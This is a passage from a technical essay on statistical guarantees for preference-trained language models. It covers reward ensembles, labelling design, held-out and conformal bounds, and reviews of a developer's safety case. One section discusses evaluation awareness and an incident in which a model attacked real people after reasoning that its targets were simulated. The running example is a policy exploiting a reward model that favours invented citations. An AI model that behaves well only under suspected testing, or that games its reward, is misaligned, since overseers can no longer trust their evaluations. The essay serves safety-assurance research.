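| Formula with $\tau=0.1$ | 0.16 |
| Variance penalty with $\tau=0.1$ | −0.09 |
| Lowest score | 0 |

If all ten models scored a rival response at 0.6, it would lose under the first two rules and win under the others. The variance-penalised score is below the lowest score in the ensemble because the scores are far from normally distributed.

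Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which removes one number to tune. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. A developer usually chooses the penalty to limit how far the policy moves, and there is no reason that value should also describe how wrong the reward model might be. Small ensembles also give rough estimates of disagreement, and with five models the relative error of the variance is about 71%.

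The formula also assumes that disagreement reflects real uncertainty. If all ten reward models learned from labellers who were impressed by invented citations, they would all give responses with invented citations a score of 1. The combined score would then be 1 under every rule in the table, whatever the value of $\tau$.

### Choosing comparisons for their effect on the policy

The designs by Scheid and colleagues limit the variance of every reward difference among the candidate pairs, but the trained policy depends on some differences much more than others. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) judge a design by the policy it produces. They generate many responses to each prompt, which is cheap, choose which pairs to send to labellers before seeing any labels, and train the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

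They measure success by the average true reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. A simplified calculation shows how the design affects this objective. If the errors in the learned reward are small, the loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat r(y)-r^*(y)\big].$$

For a linear reward, averaging over the $n$ random labels turns this into

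$$\frac{1}{2\tau n}\operatorname{tr}\big(G\,M^{-1}\big),$$

where $M$ is the information matrix per label and $G$ is the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi^*$. Directions in which the best policy's responses vary a lot get a high weight. Han and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds with a trace of this kind, assuming that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy family contains the best policy.

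In the earlier example, where C was 5 below A and B, the allocation with the smallest worst-case variance put eleven of the twelve labels on comparisons with C. If the reference policy produces the three equally often and $\tau=1$, the best policy gives C only 0.3% of the time, and the trace criterion puts seven labels on A against B and five on comparisons with C. In large samples, a team using the worst-case allocation would need about four times as many labels to reach the same loss. At $\tau=0.5$, about 94% of the labels should go to A against B.

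Han and colleagues tested their designs in simulations and by training language models on movie reviews from IMDb and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The designs consistently needed fewer labels than common ways of selecting pairs.

The small-error approximation is inaccurate for the errors that optimisation exploits. In the citation example with $\tau=0.1$, the best policy invents a citation in fewer than one in 100,000 responses, so $G$ gives these responses almost no weight. The approximate formula predicts a loss of 0.00003 from overrating them, but the trained policy invents a citation in 13% of its responses, and the actual loss is 0.12. A team that chose all its comparisons by this criterion would have little reason to label such responses beforehand. Twenty responses sampled from the trained policy would have a 94% chance of including at least one invented citation,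 although the team's labellers would still have to recognise it.

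## Which guarantees would count as assurance

Sampling from the trained policy lets a team observe the behaviour it wants to limit, which proving a theorem about the reward model does not. But twenty responses are a small sample, and users may send prompts the team never tried. A team with both a theorem and a test result needs a common standard for weighing them.

### Four tests for a guarantee

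A reasonable standard has four parts:

- The guarantee bounds the quantity that matters in deployment, such as how often the deployed policy gives harmful answers.
- Its number is not vacuous.
- Someone can check its assumptions.
- It weakens gradually when the assumptions fail.

More data doesn't fix a guarantee about the wrong quantity. In the four-response example by Zhu and colleagues, the weighted error kept shrinking with more data, but the policy stayed bad.

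The usual definition of a vacuous bound is too lenient for assurance. If regret cannot exceed 2, the definition rules out a bound of 87 but not a bound of 1.9, which is just as useless. A bound has to be low enough to affect a decision, so the team should state in advance what failure rate or loss it would accept.

An assumption is checkable if a practical observation would probably reveal a violation large enough to matter. Comparing all three pairs among three responses can reveal a failure of the Bradley-Terry model, but a bias that all labellers share will stay hidden however many labels are collected.

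A team that has checked its assumptions still needs a guarantee that weakens gradually, because checks can miss violations. In the example of ratings and response length, a lack-of-fit test detected mild curvature only 18% of the time. The guarantee should still provide some assurance after a violation that the check could have missed.

Worst-case bounds over a class of rewards do poorly by this standard. The bound by Scheid and colleagues does concern the policy's regret, but only for prompts and responses that the team listed beforehand. It is vacuous at any realistic budget, and it gives no limit if the true reward lies outside the linear class.

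The team can calculate a usable posterior probability for any quantity in its model, but the guarantee depends on the prior. In the earlier example with five ratings on brevity, the 95% interval still contains the truth 98% of the time if the prior mean is off by one prior standard deviation, but only 71% of the time if it is off by two and 20% if it is off by three.

### Bounds on the policy's performance

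Brown's *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* sets out a research programme that includes probabilistic performance bounds for reward functions learned from any type of human feedback. The basic method is to draw many reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's average reward under each, and report a low percentile. This is easy for a linear reward, because the policy's gain over the reference model is $\theta^\top\mu$, where $\mu$ is the change in its average features.

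Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and confident tone. The weight on accuracy has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight on tone has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a larger standard deviation of 0.8, because few comparisons varied the tone. Assume the posterior is normal and the weights are independent.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 0.5 | 0.3 |
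| Change in confident tone | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Expected gain in reward | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 5th percentile of the gain | 0.32 | −1.33 |

Policy Q has the higher expected gain, but about three quarters of that gain comes from a feature the data hardly cover. The percentile shows this, so it is a better guide than the learned reward alone.

The percentile only covers uncertainty within the model. Suppose a confident tone impresses labellers but makes answers worse, with a true weight of −0.5. After many more comparisons, the posterior for tone's weight might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The 5th percentile of Q's gain would then be 1.13, while the true gain would be −0.7.

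Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, obtain a bound without a prior. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and divide the prompts into two parts. With one part, they train a policy for high reward under a deliberately strict limit on cost. With the other, they score $m$ of its responses with the cost model and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

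$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. If $U$ is at most zero, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the team can keep its old model. With 4,000 responses, a mean of −0.05, a standard deviation of 2 and $\delta=0.1$, $U$ is about −0.01, so the algorithm returns the policy.

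This bound is tight and concerns the policy itself, but it limits only the average cost. If nine tenths of the responses have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. The policy satisfies the bound even though a tenth of its responses exceed the threshold for harm. The cost model also learns from human comparisons, so a kind of harm that labellers overlook may not raise the score.

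Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most $\delta$. This bound applies to the procedure, so $\delta = 0.1$ doesn't mean that 90% of the policies it returns are safe. Suppose a team runs the safety test on 90 policies that are barely unsafe, which pass 10% of the time, and 10 safe ones, which pass half the time. On average, 9 unsafe policies and 5 safe ones pass.

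In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, the algorithm never returned an unsafe policy. If the trials were independent, this rules out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which barely supports the promised limit of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials provided no evidence on whether the test stops unsafe policies. In a separate comparison on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful than an earlier method's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

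### Testing on new cases

The simplest guarantee comes from a held-out test. Suppose a team tests its reward model on 3,000 independent comparisons that it did not use in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent results between 0 and 1, the measured accuracy is, with at least 95% probability, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times3000}}\approx0.025$$

of the true accuracy. The calculation requires no prior, no linear features and no Bradley-Terry model, and the result is the same for a reward model with ten parameters as for one with ten billion.

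The 2.5-point margin assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the team collected ten comparisons on each of 300 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 comparisons provide only as much information as about 810 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 5 points.

Optimisation can also turn a rare flaw in the reward model into a common one in the policy, so accuracy is the wrong quantity to measure for most purposes. A better test samples the policy's own responses. If a share $p$ of them are harmful, the probability that 3,000 independent responses contain none is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5% when $p$ exceeds 0.1%. Finding no harmful responses therefore bounds $p$ at about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

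Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm and the scale. At a million responses a day, that rate allows a thousand harmful ones. To bound the rate at one in a million, the team would need to test about three million responses without a failure, with graders who could judge them all.

The bound also depends on the graders' skill. If they recognise only half of harmful responses, it doubles to 0.2%. If no grader looks up citations, a clean result puts no limit on how often the policy invents them.

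Using the same test to choose between policies also weakens the result, but much less. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of a clean result. If the results are independent, at least one version has a 64% chance of looking better than it is. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 20 versions corrects for this and raises the bound only to 0.2%.

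### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set limits on individual predictions. Suppose experts determine the true reward of 999 responses, and the team records how much the reward model overrates each one. If a new response comes from the same source, its overrating is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 950th smallest recorded value. Subtracting that value from the new response's score gives a lower limit on its true reward.

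The argument assumes only that the 1,000 responses are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. But the 95% is an average over prompts, so the limit could fail on every prompt of a kind that makes up 5% of the total. Selecting among responses also breaks exchangeability, and best-of-20 sampling could raise the chance of exceeding the limit from 5% to as much as 64%.

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers rarely build conformal methods into preference learning. The paper uses conformal estimates of uncertainty to weight the training loss. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) combines conformal pessimism with direct preference optimisation, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses risk control to balance competing objectives.

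Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the effect of optimisation directly. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$ that may not be safe, and form a capped policy

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi(y\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\}}{\psi},$$

where $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy. To choose $\beta$, the team takes responses from the safe policy and reweights them by how much more often the capped policy would produce them. It adds one imaginary response with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It then raises $\beta$ from a low value for as long as the weighted average loss stays within its tolerance $\alpha$.

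Suppose the safe policy invents a citation in 0.1% of its responses, the optimised policy does so in 60%, and the team tolerates 5%. If 3,000 responses from the safe policy contain three invented citations, this rule gives $\beta\approx15.8$. The capped policy then invents a citation in 3.8% of its responses.

This guarantee is also an average. Over all the samples the team might have drawn, the deployed policy would invent citations 4.7% of the time on average. But there is a 5% chance that the 3,000 responses contain no invented citation, in which case $\beta$ would be about 63 and the policy would invent citations 14% of the time.

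For losses between 0 and $B$, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the expected relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration response replaces another. This extra term can be large when failures are rare. In the example, a fourth invented citation would lower $\beta$ from 15.8 to 12.6, a relative change of 25%. If $\varepsilon$ were that large, the theorem would guarantee only 29%, nearly six times the tolerance.

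The theorem also requires a safe starting policy, a stable prompt distribution, and exact weights. Those weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to design sequences under a feasibility constraint. Without the cap, more than 80% of its outputs became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and a moderate cap slightly improved the designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts. A computer could check feasibility exactly, which nobody can do for most harms in conversation.

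### Models that suspect a test

Held-out and conformal bounds assume that deployment resembles the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that this assumption can fail because users change their behaviour, for instance by rephrasing harmful requests to avoid detection. It can also fail because a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

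*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

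Suppose the same share applied in a test with 3,000 responses and no failures. The model would have suspected a test in 2,880 cases and not in the other 120. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the bound is still 0.1%. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the 2,880 cases provide no information about deployment, and the bound rises to 2.5%. Even the 120 may not all be usable, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

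The 96% figure describes what the model considered, but doesn't measure how that affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit, which used tools for reading a model's internal activity. The audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

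A model's belief that its situation is simulated can accompany worse behaviour as well as better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

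### How large a violation would matter

When a team cannot verify an assumption, it can still calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this in 1959 for the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a hidden trait to explain all of the extra risk, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait.

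Suppose a team has tested 3,000 responses without a failure and will deploy its policy if the failure rate is below 1%. Its upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate leaves some room for error. The last row of the table assumes that the model classifies 96% of test cases, and no deployment cases, as likely tests.

| Assumption | Violation that raises the bound to 1% |
|---|---|
| Deployment brings no unfamiliar prompts | 0.9% of prompts are unfamiliar, and all of them lead to harm |
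| Each kind of prompt is as common as in the test | The kinds that lead to harm are 10 times as common |
| Graders recognise every harmful response | Graders recognise only one in ten |
| Suspecting a test makes no difference | The model fails 16 times as often when it has no suspicion |

These limits apply to one violation at a time. If graders miss half of the harmful responses and dangerous prompts are also five times as common as in the test, the bound is already 1%.

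The same approach works for labellers' biases. In the example with two policies, Q's expected gain falls to zero if labellers' misplaced liking for confident tone accounts for 0.65 of the weight learned for that tone. A bias of that size would turn an even comparison into a 66% preference, which is quite plausible. P's expected gain stays positive for biases up to 3.0, which would turn an even comparison into a 95% preference. A team that cannot measure the bias could still use these thresholds to decide that P is the safer choice.

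A sensitivity analysis covers only the violations that someone thought to include, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. But it lets experts discuss a more sensible question than whether an assumption is true, since the answer to that is usually no.

The table compares the main kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Bounds what matters | Useful number | Checkable assumptions | Weakens gradually |
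|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform minimax bound | Partly: regret on listed responses | No, at realistic budgets | Partly | Usually not |
| Posterior probability | Depends on the quantity chosen | Yes | Partly: the prior is hard to check | Only for small errors |
| High-confidence bound on the policy | Yes, if the learned score is right | Yes | Partly: the score needs outside checks | Only if the score's error is small |
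| Held-out test of the policy | Yes, for harms that graders recognise | Yes, but not for very rare harms | Partly: deployment may differ | Yes |
| Conformal bound | Yes, but only on average | Often | Partly: deployment may differ | Yes, without further selection |
| Sensitivity analysis | As good as the guarantee it starts from | Yes, if the limits are informative | It asks how far they can fail | Yes, for the violations it includes |

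No row passes every test. The best available combination is a held-out test of the policy's own responses with a sensitivity analysis. Its main weakness is that it can't establish very low failure rates, so a team also needs other evidence for catastrophic harms.

### A review of a developer's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such evidence. Its case that the risk from misaligned models is low consists of eight claims, none of which is a bound on a reward model's error. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate some of the harm if such misalignment existed.

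Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

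The four tests help explain how the reviewers could accept the conclusion and still criticise the argument. The case addresses the right quantity, catastrophic harm. But its main claims use words such as "unlikely", which make it hard to tell whether the probability is low enough for the decision at hand. An argument from limited capabilities also stops holding as the models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

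The review also shows that one party may be able to check an assumption that another cannot. Anthropic's internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

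METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take such conclusions partly on trust, which is a drawback if a guarantee is meant to persuade people who don't trust the developer.

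### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want proofs instead of this kind of judgement. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

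Proofs avoid several of the problems above. A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test, and it holds even if the model can detect when it is being tested. A regulator can also check a proof without trusting the developer or the AI system that wrote the proof.

Worst-case reasoning is also easier to defend here than in Savage's examples, because policy optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model overrates, whereas nature does not select for anyone's losses. It is therefore reasonable to plan for the worst error that this search could find.

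Critics answer that most of the risk lies in the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that for many of the threats people worry about, such as those involving human biology, nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to support a proof about the real world. The arithmetic supports this concern. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall limit is about 1%, and a better proof would not lower it.

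For systems trained on preference data, the critics have a strong case. The learned reward is in effect the specification, and labellers' shared biases, hidden disagreements and strategic answers become part of it. If the reward model scores invented citations highly, a proof that a policy maximises the learned reward gives no assurance that the policy will cite real sources.

Advocates can reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It might only require that a program never open a network connection, which engineers can define exactly. The disagreement is then about how much of the danger such narrow properties cover. They can't cover misleading advice, because that harm depends on what the text means.

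Some narrow properties are still useful for preference-trained models. The capped policy of Prinster and colleagues cannot make any response more than $\beta/\psi$ times as common as it is under the safe policy, whatever labellers believe. In the citation example this factor is 38, so a harm that occurs in 0.1% of the safe policy's responses can occur in at most 3.8% of the capped policy's. The factor follows from the definition of the capped policy, but the harm's rate under the safe policy has to be measured in a test, with graders who can recognise the harm.
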